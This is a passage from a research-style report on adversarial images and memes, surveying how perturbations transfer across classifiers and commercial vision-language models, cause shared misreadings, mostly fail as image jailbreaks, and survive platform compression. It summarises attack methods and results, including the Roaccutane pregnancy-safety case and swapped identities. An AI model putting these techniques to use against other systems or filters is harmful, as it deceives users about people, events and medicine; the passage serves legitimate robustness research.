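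Several differences could explain why these rates are so much higher than those for deepfake detectors. The perturbation budget was larger, and the strongest methods were built to transfer. ImageNet's labels also include many breeds of dog, so a small change to the image can produce a wrong label that is nearly right, whereas a deepfake detector has only two labels, real and fake.

In their review, Wang and colleagues criticize how researchers have compared attacks. Several newer methods for refining the gradient did no better in the benchmark than an older one, and the reviewers attribute the newer methods' apparent progress to unfair comparisons. Some researchers who proposed attacks that transform the picture had compared them with gradient methods, which are often weaker, instead of with attacks of the same kind. Wang and colleagues also recommend testing on the latest weights for popular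 networks, because these are more robust than earlier ones.

They also criticize several studies for testing perturbed images as they came out of the calculation, with fractional pixel values that an ordinary image file cannot hold. A meme is always a saved file, so success rates from these tests may be too high for memes, even before a platform processes the upload.

### Any wrong label or a chosen one

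Most of these figures are for untargeted attacks, which succeed if the classifier gives any wrong label. Targeted attacks, which must produce a label the attacker chose, usually succeeded much less often. The benchmark tested eleven methods in both forms, and seven of them used only ResNet-50 as the surrogate, which allows a fairly direct comparison. On the seven unseen ordinary classifiers, four of these methods produced some wrong label between 79% and 97% of the time on average, but the chosen label only 15% to 27% of the time, even though the targeted versions ran for 300 steps instead of 10. Two others, which seldom produced the chosen label even on the surrogate, fell from 70% and 81% to below 4%. The last method fell only from 85% to 78%.

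The method with the highest untargeted rate was among those whose rates fell sharply. An attack's reputation for transfer is therefore weak evidence about whether it could make many filters raise the same false alarm.

Untargeted images can still produce matching errors by accident. Liu and colleagues found that networks with 1,000 possible labels often gave the same wrong one, a pattern they called "the same mistake effect". But the attacker does not control the label. If every system mistakes a cat for another animal, that error should not trigger a violence filter.

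### From single success rates to joint failure

Suppose four systems each misread half of a batch of adversarial images. All four fail on 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25% of the images if their errors are independent, and on 50% if their errors coincide completely. The attack's average success rate is 50% in both cases.

The share of images that fool every system can be no higher than the share that fool the most resistant one, and no lower than 100% minus the sum of the shares that fail to fool each system. These limits are close together when the success rates on individual systems are very high, but too far apart to be useful when those rates are around 50%.

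Wang and colleagues' benchmark reports only averages for each model, but these are enough to estimate how often one image fools all of them. The strongest untargeted attack missed on 1.2% of images for the easiest of the seven unseen classifiers and on 9.4% for the hardest. The seven miss rates add up to 24.6%, so even if no two misses fell on the same image, about 75% of the images must have fooled all seven classifiers. The true figure could be as high as 91%.

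So one image can fool many classifiers at once, and under favourable conditions it usually does. Here the attacks had a large budget, the targets were undefended research models that all did the same task, the images went through no upload processing, and any wrong label counted as a success. For the best targeted attack in the benchmark, the same arithmetic shows that between zero and 41.5% of images made all seven classifiers give the chosen label, so it is unclear whether any image did.

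Some images are easier to attack than others, and this alone makes different systems' errors coincide. Suppose half the images in a batch are easy to attack, and each of four systems misreads 90% of them but only 10% of the rest. Each system then fails on half the batch. If the systems' errors are unrelated within each half, all four fail together on about 33% of the images, about five times the 6.25% expected if their errors were independent across the whole batch.

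Some photographs are easier than others to turn into adversarial images that fool several classifiers. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021), in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, began with 19,025 ImageNet photographs that seven classifiers all labelled correctly. They called a photograph fragile if ordinary noise or a change of contrast made at least one classifier mislabel it. About half were fragile, and with the same attacks and classifiers, their adversarial versions transferred far more often than those of the other photographs. *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* (2023) reports that the same pictures remained difficult whichever attack the researchers tried.

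The choice of test photographs can affect a published transfer rate. When Ozbulak and colleagues drew different random sets of 1,000 photographs from their collection, the rate varied by up to 12.5 percentage points. People making memes don't choose images at random, and a popular template may happen to be easy or hard to alter in a way that fools several classifiers.

### What a shared encoder does to the arithmetic

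Shared components can make errors coincide even more often. Suppose four companies build their filters on the same public vision encoder. On 40% of the images, the perturbation corrupts the embedding so badly that every filter fails. On the other 60%, each filter fails independently one time in six. Each filter then fails on half the images, as before, but all four fail together on just over 40%.

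As more companies' systems are added, the chance that one image fools all of them soon becomes negligible if their errors are independent, but stays at about 40% if they share an encoder.

| Number of systems, each failing on 50% of images | Independent errors | Shared encoder | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 41.7% | 50% |
| 4 | 6.25% | 40.0% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 40.0% | 50% |

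The 40% in this example is invented, and real systems are less uniform. Each company trains its own final layers and sets its own threshold, and some also retrain the encoder. So a corrupted embedding may push one filter's score over its threshold but not another's.

Still, *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes an attack that uses only the vision encoder, not the much larger language model behind it. The attack worked against several vision-language models and took less time and memory than an attack on a whole model.

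An attacker who doesn't have the target encoder can still often fool it by using a related one. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) tested whether adversarial examples made on one version of CLIP stopped other models from matching pictures to their captions. The attack succeeded 83.5% of the time on a second version of CLIP, although one version is a transformer and the other a convolutional network. It succeeded 32.0% of the time on ALBEF, a different image-text model. Attacks made on ALBEF succeeded 62.3% of the time on the first version of CLIP, so success does not depend only on whether the encoders belong to the same family.

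There is less evidence on encoders that companies have adapted to their own tasks. *Bridging the Task Gap* (2025) describes transfer between the original CLIP and its specialised versions as "underexplored" and claims to be the first systematic study of it. This gap is serious because a deployed filter is more likely to contain an adapted encoder than an unmodified one.

### Correlated errors without an attacker

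Researchers have studied shared mistakes more thoroughly in systems that nobody is attacking. They usually call the cause algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farms that grow a single crop and can lose all of it to one disease. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed mathematically that when many decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, their decisions can become worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than what any one of them used before. This can happen without a sudden shock such as an attack.

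Different systems can share training data or models. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed that decision-makers who share these will tend to fail the same people. In their tests on fairness benchmarks, sharing training data reliably had this effect. The equivalent for a meme would be a picture that every platform wrongly removes, leaving the person who posted it with nowhere else to post it.

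A measure of shared mistakes has to allow for chance, since two poor classifiers will often be wrong together just because both are often wrong. A common measure is error consistency, which *LAION-C* (2025) explains. It counts how often two classifiers are both right or both wrong on the same image, subtracts the agreement expected by chance, and scales the result so that 1 means perfect agreement.

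*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) compared the mistakes of 17 vision-language models from eight families on questions about pictures. On the main test, the correlation between two models' results averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. By one statistical measure, the 17 models were about as varied as three independent ones.

On 1.1% of the roughly 20,000 questions, none of the 17 models was right. Given their individual accuracies, this would have happened on fewer than one question in a billion if their errors had been independent. Some of the excess probably comes from ambiguous questions or faulty answer keys, which would make independent models fail together too.

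As models improve, their mistakes may become more alike. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found this pattern in language models, after allowing for the higher accuracy of more capable models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reached a similar conclusion and also linked similarity to having the same developer or base design.

This research makes it unsafe to assume that different companies' systems fail independently, but it does not establish how they would respond to a perturbed image. Two models may both misread a blurred sign, yet be vulnerable to quite different adversarial perturbations. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) gives widespread failure under adversarial attack as one reason to study correlated errors, and *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) looks for ways to limit how often individually accurate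 models err together. Neither aim requires errors to be equally correlated on perturbed and unperturbed images.

### Who has counted failures image by image

Measuring joint failure directly requires a record of which models failed on each adversarial image. Most papers, including the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, report only an attack success rate for each model, sometimes with an overall mean. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) likewise charts results for 19 vision-language models separately and then averages them, so readers cannot tell from the charts how many images fooled all 19.

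Ozbulak and colleagues came closer to answering this question by publishing statistics for every photograph. Seven classifiers form 42 ordered pairs, so each photograph's score counts its successful transfers, from 0 to 42. A high score means that many models are vulnerable on that photograph. It does not prove that one file fooled them all, because the score combines versions made on different surrogates and saved at different strengths.

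Mamede and colleagues report success rates for pairs of detectors, but they also released all 240,000 adversarial images and their evaluation code. Anyone could run the images through a set of detectors and count how often several fail on the same image.

Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, propose a measure for groups of models. It is the smallest number of adversarial versions of a picture that together fool a chosen share of the group, divided by the number of models in the group. A lower score means an attacker needs fewer versions of a meme. Suppose the goal is to fool 85% of a group of 20, or 17 models. If one version fools all 17, the score is 1/20, or 0.05. If each of the 17 needs its own version, the score is 17/20, or 0.85.

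The experiments tested the measure on classifiers of handwritten digits, with full access to every model. In the first, it took more versions to fool groups with more varied designs and training. In the second, 20 varied classifiers were trained further on labels from a single "teacher" network. The number of versions needed to fool 85% of the group fell substantially, but the success rate against individual classifiers hardly changed, so a company checking only its own filter would not have noticed the problem. However, digit classifiers are very simple, and an attacker on social media would not have access to every model.

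*XSPA* (2026), which studies perturbations confined to a sparse X-shaped pattern, includes a rare test of joint failure across different kinds of system. It gave the same 214 adversarial images to CLIP as a classifier, to a captioning model and to a model that answers questions about pictures, and counted only errors that matched a planned target. CLIP chose the target category for 177 images (83%). The question-answering model gave at least one planned wrong answer for nine, and the captioning model never mentioned the target, so no image made all three fail as planned. A second attack fooled CLIP on 203 of the images but had the same joint result. Success against CLIP was therefore almost no guide to success against the other two models. Both attacks altered relatively few pixels, and a perturbation spread over the whole picture might transfer better.

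## Do adversarial images fool commercial vision-language models?

Commercial assistants are harder to attack than benchmark classifiers. Their developers keep the weights private and seldom say which vision encoder a model uses, and the models reply in sentences instead of picking from a list of labels. Even so, during 2026 researchers fooled models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI with images made using only public models. Success rates ranged from under 20% to 100%, depending on the task, the images and the perturbation budget.

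Zhang and three colleagues at ETH Zurich looked most closely at what adversarial images could do to users. They tested the images on six production models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Llama 4 Maverick.

### Moving a picture's embedding

Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, explain why the vision encoder is a good target. Developers often reuse a pretrained encoder, including its weaknesses, and any error it makes in processing an image passes to every later stage.

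Zhang and colleagues used several public versions of CLIP as surrogates. Because CLIP places pictures and text in the same space, the target can be either another picture or a phrase. Write E₁ to Eₖ for the encoders, t for the target and x′ for the adversarial image. The attacker looks for the x′ within the budget that makes this sum as large as possible:

cos(E₁(x′), E₁(t)) + … + cos(Eₖ(x′), Eₖ(t))

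Each term is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, so it is largest when they point in the same direction. The sum does not involve GPT-5.4 or Claude, so the attack works on those models only if their own encoders also map the altered picture near the target.

Earlier papers had already shown that such images could fool production models. Zhang and colleagues credit several, including *Transferable adversarial attacks on black-box vision-language models* (2025), by Hu, Yu and colleagues. Shahgir, Khan and colleagues report in *Beyond Random Starts* (2026) that the 2025 paper explored using several target pictures for one image. Zhang and colleagues used a basic method to show how little an attacker needs. Their new question was what an attacker could lead a person to believe.

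To find the limits, the researchers imagined an attacker who fully controls what the model sees, while people still see the original picture. The model would answer truthfully about the wrong picture, so it could easily name the wrong person. But if asked "who died today?", a model with access to current news would not say Elon Musk, because no picture makes that answer true. The attacker would need a vaguer question. In one test, the researchers perturbed a headline about a billionaire's death towards a photograph of Musk and asked Grok who it was. Grok named Musk, and anyone reading that reply beside the headline would wrongly conclude for themselves that Musk had died. Someone who releases a meme cannot rely on this, because other people will choose the questions.

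### Eight photographs of real events

Zhang and colleagues took eight photographs of well-documented events, including the Apollo 11 moon landing, the September 11 attacks and the assassination of John F. Kennedy. They perturbed each photograph towards the phrase "fake news", with a budget of 8/255, and asked each of six models five times whether it was authentic. Claude Opus 4.6 called the event fake in 15 of its 40 answers, and a Gemini 3 image model did so in all 40. The table also includes results from a second experiment, in which the researchers asked models to name people.

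| Model | Called a real event fake | Named the attacker's chosen person | Failed to name the right person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100% | not tested | not tested |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5% | refuses to identify people | refuses to identify people |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | refuses to identify people | refuses to identify people |
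| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not tested | 22.2% | 84.4% |

Some of the "fake" verdicts may be reactions to noise in the images and have little to do with the phrase "fake news". A perturbed photograph is an altered file, and the models can sometimes detect this. In a separate test, the researchers showed models a portrait beside its adversarial version and asked which one someone had manipulated. The models chose correctly and pointed to visible noise. The study doesn't report how often the models called the unaltered photographs fake, which would have helped to separate the two explanations. Under either explanation, a user who was told that the moon landing photograph was fake would be misled.

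For seven of the eight photographs, every model gave the wrong verdict at least once in five attempts. This is a much weaker result than simultaneous failure, because the models could have been wrong on different attempts. If six models are each wrong one time in five, and their errors are independent, the chance that all six are wrong when each is asked once is 1 in 15,625.

The averages in the table give a better estimate. If every photograph fooled each model at that model's average rate, and the models' answers were independent, all six would be wrong together in about 8% of rounds. Some photographs probably fooled all the models more easily than others did, which would raise the figure. The true figure could be as low as zero and cannot exceed Claude's average of 37.5%.

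But a meme can do harm without making many systems fail at once. If a model errs once in five attempts, it misleads about 200 of every 1,000 people who ask it about the picture. The other 800 get the right answer, so the error would be easier to expose than one that every user received.

### Ninety swapped identities

The second experiment is less ambiguous, because visible noise would not make a model give one particular wrong name. Zhang and colleagues took photographs of ten public figures, including Beyoncé, Jackie Chan and Taylor Swift. They made nine versions of each photograph, one perturbed towards each of the other nine people, and asked four models to name the person in each of the 90 images.

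The models named the attacker's chosen person in 22% to 54% of cases and failed to name the right person in 84% to 96%. Hiding an identity was therefore much easier than replacing it with a chosen one, just as untargeted attacks on classifiers usually succeed more often than targeted ones.

These rates correspond to failures on 79, 86, 86 and 76 of the 90 images, so the four models together gave the right name 33 times. All four models therefore failed on at least 57 images (63%), the number left if each correct answer was for a different image. A reply that names nobody counts as a failure here, so some of these failures may not be false identifications. All four models may have given the attacker's chosen name for as many as 20 images or for none.

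Similar faces were easier to swap. When both people were men, the models gave the chosen name 52% of the time, compared with 23% when the photograph showed a man and the target was a woman. The researchers warn that the groups were small and that pose, camera angle and skin tone may also have mattered. The models hardly ever gave the chosen name at a perturbation budget of 4/255, but all four did so more than half the time at 16/255.

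A few tests with single images suggest how such errors could spread. When the researchers perturbed a photograph of Donald Trump towards Elon Musk, Google's reverse image search returned results about Musk. When they perturbed a photograph of the serial killer Ted Bundy towards an AI-generated face, Google, Bing and Yandex all returned only generic results. So a search engine might point to the wrong person or fail to find the right one, but the study doesn't report how often either happens.

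The study's clearest joint failure involved Roaccutane, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. The researchers perturbed a picture of the drug to make models see a prenatal supplement, then asked whether it was safe to take during pregnancy. Five of the six production models each answered yes in all five attempts. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the drug and gave a warning. The attack needed a perturbation budget of 32/255, four times the usual one, because the packaging carries text that models can read.

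Smaller changes were enough to alter the models' judgements of quality. Every model the researchers tested preferred a $440 watch to a $50 one, but all of them switched when the picture of the cheaper watch was perturbed towards a Rolex. With another pair of watches, a perturbation budget of 4/255 reversed most models' recommendations. The researchers' perturbed images also often got past safety filters.

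### Chosen pictures, visible traces and revealing answers

Zhang and colleagues chose their original and target pictures by hand, and they say that some combinations work much better than others. They deny showing only their successes, and the two experiments with several models support this, since both include many failures. But the rates apply to famous faces and famous photographs that the researchers considered suitable, so a random selection of memes might give quite different results.

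The researchers call their rates strict lower bounds, because a real attacker could test many versions in private and release only those that worked. This argument is good for an attack on one assistant that anyone can query, but weaker for a meme that will also pass through closed moderation systems, where the attacker cannot check the result.

Even at 4/255 or 8/255, the perturbations may contain shapes that an attentive person can see in a high-resolution picture. To examine this, the researchers started from random noise and moved its embedding towards that of the phrase "Elon Musk is smoking". The resulting image contained a smoking figure resembling Musk and fragments of the words. The researchers suggest that such recognisable content may partly explain why the images transfer so well. If so, an attacker may have trouble making a perturbation that is both invisible and effective on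 many models.

A model's answer may also show that it misread the image. Grok recommended a pair of worn-out shoes over new ones after researchers perturbed the image of the old pair towards Nike Air Jordans, but it praised their "Air Jordan styling". In another test, it warned that the painkiller Tylenol was unsafe during pregnancy, then discussed Roaccutane by name. Anyone who read that far would realise that the model was describing something else, but short answers do not include this clue.

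### Tests on newer models

All six of these models were current in early 2026, and their developers have since released successors. Three later papers tested newer models or stronger attacks, and all used targeted attacks. The researchers give each attack a source picture and an unrelated target picture, then ask a commercial model to describe the altered source picture. In the tests by Shahgir and colleagues and in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026), another model then scores how similar this description is to one of the target picture, on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack succeeds if the score is at least 0.5.

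This test is looser than checking whether a model names the right person, since two descriptions can be similar without matching in detail. Accidental matches still seem rare, though. The weakest attack Jia and colleagues tried on six commercial models succeeded only 0.1% of the time on average.

The table gives the success rate of each paper's strongest attack against one model from each company. The last row is for pictures from ImageNet categories that Shahgir and colleagues had also used to train their attack.

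| Paper | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| *One Attack to Fool Them All* | GPT-5.4: 77.2% | Claude 4.6: 81.6% | Gemini 3.1: 80.9% |
| Jia and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol: 61.4% | Claude Opus 5: 75.6% | Gemini 3.7 Flash: 81.2% |
| Shahgir and colleagues | GPT-6.1 Sol: 36.8% | Claude Opus 5.5: 72.1% | Gemini 4 Argon: 50.7% |

The three papers don't establish that OpenAI's models are becoming more robust, because they used different attacks, and Shahgir and colleagues also used different pictures. Jia and colleagues allow a fairer comparison because they ran the same attack on two generations of models with the same 1,000 pairs of pictures. The attack's success rate fell from 69.6% on GPT-5.5 to between 55.7% and 61.4% on three versions of GPT-5.6. It also fell from 82.2% on Claude Opus 4.8 to 75.6% on Claude Opus 5, but rose from 77.6% on Gemini 3.5 Flash to 81.2% on Gemini 3.7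 Flash.

Better attacks more than made up for these changes. On GPT-5.6 Luna, the best older attack in the comparison succeeded 25.0% of the time, while the new one succeeded 55.7% of the time. A developer who tests a model against last year's attacks may greatly underestimate the risk.

How easily Claude models are fooled depends on the task. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most resistant model when Zhang and colleagues asked about famous events, but Claude models were among the easiest to fool when researchers asked only for a description. One possible reason is that a model can use other knowledge to answer a question about a famous event, whereas a description depends almost entirely on the picture.

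Attack success also depends on the photographs and the perturbation budget. The best attack by Shahgir and colleagues succeeded an average of 53.2% of the time against the three commercial models in the table when it used photographs from ImageNet, and 34.3% when it used photographs from ObjectNet, a separate collection. Shahgir and colleagues used a budget of 16/255, as did Jia and colleagues, which is twice the usual budget of Zhang and colleagues. When Shahgir and colleagues halved their budget in tests on open-weight models, the success rate fell from 69.0% to 25.4%. The high rates in recent papers therefore depend on perturbations that people are more likely to notice.

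*One Attack to Fool Them All* found that raising a model's reasoning effort did not reliably protect it and sometimes made the attack more effective. This is plausible because a model that starts from a wrong embedding can reason carefully about content that isn't in the image.

### The same picture in several companies' models

*One Attack to Fool Them All* includes an example in which one adversarial image led six commercial models to describe the same market scene, which the picture did not show. When the researchers asked questions about the image, the models' answers also fitted the false scene. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) reports similar examples with GPT, Gemini and Claude, used through their ordinary browser interfaces. All three described a panda as a dog, and a pizza as elephants in their natural surroundings. Their descriptions of a bird picture only drifted towards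 metal or scissors.

Such examples prove that a shared misreading can happen, but researchers tend to pick striking ones. The rates that Jia and colleagues report show that it is not rare. Their attack doesn't query the commercial models, so the same image file for each pair can be used on all of them. It failed on 38.6% of the images for GPT-5.6 Sol, 24.4% for Claude Opus 5 and 18.8% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. These rates add up to 81.8%, so even if no two failures fell on the same image, at least 18% of the images must have made all three models describe something like the target. The true share could be as high as 61%.

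At least 180 of 1,000 images led three models from competing companies to make roughly the same mistake, one the attacker had chosen. This goes further than the classifier benchmark, whose targeted results didn't show whether any image made all seven classifiers give the chosen label. The same arithmetic doesn't guarantee that any image fooled all five models that Jia and colleagues tested in August 2026, or all three of the newest models in the table. But at least 22% of the images must have fooled both Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon.

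### Why misreadings transfer and image jailbreaks mostly do not

An image jailbreak makes a model ignore its safety rules. An attacker can calculate one in much the same way as an adversarial image, but wants the model to give certain answers, whatever the picture seems to show. If jailbreaks transferred between models as well as misreadings do, one meme could disable the safety training of many assistants. The evidence so far suggests that jailbreaks are much harder to transfer.

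*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of whether image jailbreaks transfer, covering more than 40 open-weight models. The images always jailbroke the surrogate models used to compute them, but had little or no effect on other models. Using eight surrogates at once did not improve transfer, although it usually does with classifiers. It also made no difference whether the surrogate and the target shared a vision encoder or a language model.

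Attacks transferred only between nearly identical models. In one test, four models started from identical components, and three of them were trained on some extra data. An image made on the first model raised the others' scores for harmful and useful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the first model itself. With eight surrogates nearly identical to the target, the attack reached nearly full strength, except against a target trained in two stages instead of one. The researchers reported that they had tried hard to make transferable image jailbreaks and mostly failed, but they did not claim that such jailbreaks were impossible.

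They offered two possible explanations. One is that an image gives the attacker too much freedom. The number of possible 512 × 512 images has nearly two million digits, so the calculation can easily find one that exploits a peculiarity of the surrogate. This cannot be the whole explanation, because attackers who want a misreading also have an enormous number of images to choose from, and their attacks do transfer.

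The other explanation concerns the connector, which converts the vision encoder's output into numbers the language model can use. Two-stage training changes how the connector develops, and it was enough to stop transfer between otherwise identical models. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* develops this idea with an example in which two networks compute the same function, but the second's internal numbers are a rotated copy of the first's.

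Suppose the first network calculates its output as w·φ(x), where φ(x) is a list of H internal numbers and w is a list of weights. An attacker adds a change δ directly to the internal numbers, which moves the output by w·δ. In the second network, the same change moves the output by w·(Qδ), where Q is the rotation. If Q is random, the output is as likely to move in the wrong direction as in the right one. When δ is the best change for the first network, the average size of the effect on the second, relative to the first, is about

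√(2 / (πH)).

With 4,096 internal numbers, a common size in language models, this is only about 1.2%.

The connector seems to be the main obstacle to transferring image jailbreaks between models. A change to the pixels still affects both networks equally, but according to the paper, the language model never handles the pixels. It receives a list of internal numbers from the connector, and a jailbreak has to produce numbers that make that particular language model obey. When the researchers compared how different models represent the same pictures, no two models had similar representations after the connector. The attacks did transfer when the researchers bypassed the vision encoder and connector and attacked the language models' input directly.

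The paper did not test misreadings in vision-language models, but its explanation fits them well. Developers train each connector to pass the picture's content to the language model. If a perturbation makes two encoders represent a cat as a dog, each connector will convert "dog" into the form its own language model uses, so the meaning stays the same even though the internal numbers differ. Connectors do not help a jailbreak transfer in this way, because no developer trains one to pass on a hidden command that works only in someone else's model.

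This explanation requires different encoders to represent content in similar ways, and there is some evidence that they do. *One Attack to Fool Them All* compared two CLIP encoders with the encoders of two open-weight vision-language models by measuring whether they treat the same pictures as alike. It found similarities in the later layers, which represent content more than edges and textures. Zhang and colleagues explain transfer inconsistently, attributing it to "low-level perceptual representations" in one place and to meaningful concepts, such as a smoking figure, in another. The similarities in later layers favour the second explanation, but nobody can make the same measurement on the private encoders of GPT or Claude.

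Newer research has found the same difference. *Attention Hijacking* (2026) describes an attack that makes a model give a chosen response to many different questions about an image. It worked well on the model the researchers made the image for but transferred weakly to others, as did the older methods they compared it with. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) does report image jailbreaks that transfer to some models, but the results vary with the surrogate and the target. For now, an adversarial meme is much more likely to make many assistants misdescribe it than to make them ignore their safety rules.

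## Does the perturbation survive posting, compression and captions?

Most of the success rates so far come from images that went straight from the attacker's computer to the model. But when someone posts a meme, the platform rewrites the file, and other users then screenshot it, crop it and add captions.

The resulting changes in pixel values can be larger than the perturbation itself. In Facebook tests by Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)*, the platform's processing typically altered pixel values by about 5 steps out of 255, while the perturbations had a budget of 1 step. Many of the images still fooled the classifier afterwards. (This is a different group from the Liu and colleagues who compared five networks in 2016.)

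A perturbation can survive posting because the platform's changes to the image have no particular direction, so their effects on a model's score mostly cancel out, as random noise does. The attack fails when the processing removes enough of the perturbation.

### From upload to download

Researchers work out what a platform does to pictures by uploading them, downloading them and comparing the two versions. Drawing on earlier work of this kind, Liu and colleagues describe four operations Facebook performs. It converts the file to pixel values and limits them to the range 0 to 255. It shrinks pictures larger than 2,048 pixels. It applies an enhancement filter that adapts to each picture, so outsiders don't know exactly what the filter does. Finally, it saves the result as a JPEG.

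JPEG has a quality setting, usually on a scale up to 100, and lower settings produce smaller files but damage the image more. Liu and colleagues uploaded 3,000 images and read the settings from the returned files. Facebook used 92 for most of them. The most common settings on two Chinese services were 85 for QQ and 58 for WeChat.

### Why JPEG removes some patterns and spares others

JPEG first separates brightness from colour and usually stores the colour at a lower resolution. This weakens perturbations that change red, green and blue differently from one pixel to the next. JPEG then cuts the picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block with 64 numbers. One number gives the block's average brightness, and the others give the strength of wave patterns ranging from broad gradients to the finest chequerboard.

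JPEG then divides each number by a step size, rounds the result to a whole number and stores it. This rounding causes the main loss. A program that opens the file multiplies by the step size again, but it cannot recover what the rounding removed. The steps are larger for fine patterns, because people hardly notice small errors in them. The table gives two of the 64 step sizes in JPEG's standard brightness table.

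| Quality setting | Example | Step for average brightness | Step for finest pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | Most Facebook uploads | 3 | 16 |
| 85 | QQ | 5 | 30 |
| 58 | WeChat | 13 | 83 |

In a block of clear sky, JPEG's number for the finest pattern is 0. If the attacker adds 1 to every second pixel and subtracts 1 from the rest, in a chequerboard pattern, that number rises to about 6.6. At quality 92, JPEG divides it by 16 and rounds the result, 0.41, to 0, so the pattern disappears. A change of 2 per pixel gives 0.82, which rounds to 1, and much of the pattern remains. At WeChat's setting, the chequerboard would need a change of 7 per pixel to survive.

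Suppose the attacker makes the whole block brighter by 1. Each pixel changes no more than it did in the first chequerboard, but the number for average brightness rises by 8. That is more than two steps at quality 92, so the change survives. At WeChat's setting it is less than one step, so some blocks will jump by a full step and others won't move, depending on how close they were to a rounding boundary. Over many blocks, the average rise is still about 8.

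Fine patterns can survive in the same way in grass or hair, where the numbers for fine detail are not all close to 0. So whether a perturbation survives depends on its size, how fine it is and the picture underneath.

*Architecture-Agnostic Feature Synergy for Universal Defense Against Heterogeneous Generative Threats* (2026) gives the same explanation for why JPEG weakens many pixel-level attacks. It proposes perturbing the features that a model extracts from the picture, which should depend less on tiny details. After JPEG compression, this method did slightly better than an older one, scoring 0.607 against 0.637 on a similarity scale where a lower score means that the perturbation still has more effect.

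Much of the research on whether perturbations survive posting comes from people who want to protect photographs from face recognition or AI editing. Their protection, like an attack, fails if posting the photograph removes the perturbation. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey of this work, describes newer methods that put their perturbations into patterns of medium fineness, which compression tends to preserve.

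A perturbation suited to JPEG may still not survive compression if the image has barely crossed the model's decision boundary. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) compressed images of cats that three black-box attacks had altered so that a classifier labelled them as dogs. Images from two of the attacks rarely fooled the classifier after compression, although one of the two builds its perturbations from the same wave patterns that JPEG uses. The classifier's confidence in the wrong label fell little for most of the third attack's images. Attacks that refine an image by querying the target often stop as soon as the label changes, which leaves no margin for later damage.

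### An early test of JPEG

In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) tested whether saving an adversarial image as a JPEG undoes the attack. They perturbed the ImageNet validation photographs with the single-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues, changing each pixel value by at most 1, 5 or 10 steps out of 255, and saved the results at JPEG quality 75.

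On the original photographs, the classifier's top label had an average probability of about 0.6. A perturbation of 1 step reduced that label's probability to below 0.15, and JPEG compression raised it back to just over 0.4. With perturbations of 5 and 10 steps, compression hardly raised it.

The researchers also checked whether any noise of the same size would have worked. They took the changes JPEG had made to each image, shuffled them among the pixels and added them to the adversarial image. This did not restore the right label, whose average probability fell even further. JPEG's effect therefore depends on which changes it makes, as well as their size.

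Dziugaite and colleagues suggested that perturbations push a picture outside the set of images that JPEG normally produces, and that saving it again pulls it back. They could not yet explain why this worked only for small perturbations. JPEG's rounding may explain it. If a perturbation of 1 step per pixel is spread evenly over a block's 64 numbers, it changes each by about 1. At quality 75 the smallest rounding step for brightness is 5, so rounding removes most of these changes. A perturbation of 10 steps per pixel changes each number by about 10, and many of those changes survive.

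### Facebook, WeChat and QQ

Liu and colleagues sent 200 adversarial images through Facebook, 100 through WeChat and 50 through QQ, then downloaded them and counted how many still made a classifier give any wrong label. The main comparison across all three platforms used a version of VGG-19.

They started with four standard attacks. C&W looks for the smallest change that produces an error. The other three limit the change to each pixel value, to 1 level out of 255 for Facebook, 2 for QQ and 3 for WeChat. FGSM is the single-step method that Dziugaite and colleagues had used, PGD takes many small steps, and MI-FGSM takes several steps that each keep some of the previous direction. Before the images were uploaded, each attack fooled the classifier on 98% to 100% of them.

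The researchers then made a second version of each attack. They trained a network on pairs of images from before and after upload to imitate a platform's processing, then calculated perturbations that would fool the classifier both with and without this simulated processing. The table gives success rates after the real upload, first for the standard attack and then for the optimised version.

| Attack | Facebook | WeChat | QQ |
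|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | 12% → 70% | 22% → 65% | 20% → 60% |
| PGD | 45% → 93% | 20% → 64% | 8% → 60% |
| FGSM | 81.5% → 90.5% | 34% → 71% | 46% → 64% |
| MI-FGSM | 77.5% → 94.5% | 34% → 80% | 24% → 70% |

C&W collapsed because it looks for the smallest change that works, so its images lie just past the classifier's boundary and a slight disturbance can push them back. With the same budget, FGSM's single-step images survived Facebook far better than PGD's many-step images, although both had worked almost perfectly before posting. Single-step images also transferred better to another network in the benchmark of Wang and colleagues. In both cases, the extra steps may have fitted the perturbation too closely to the exact conditions it was made for.

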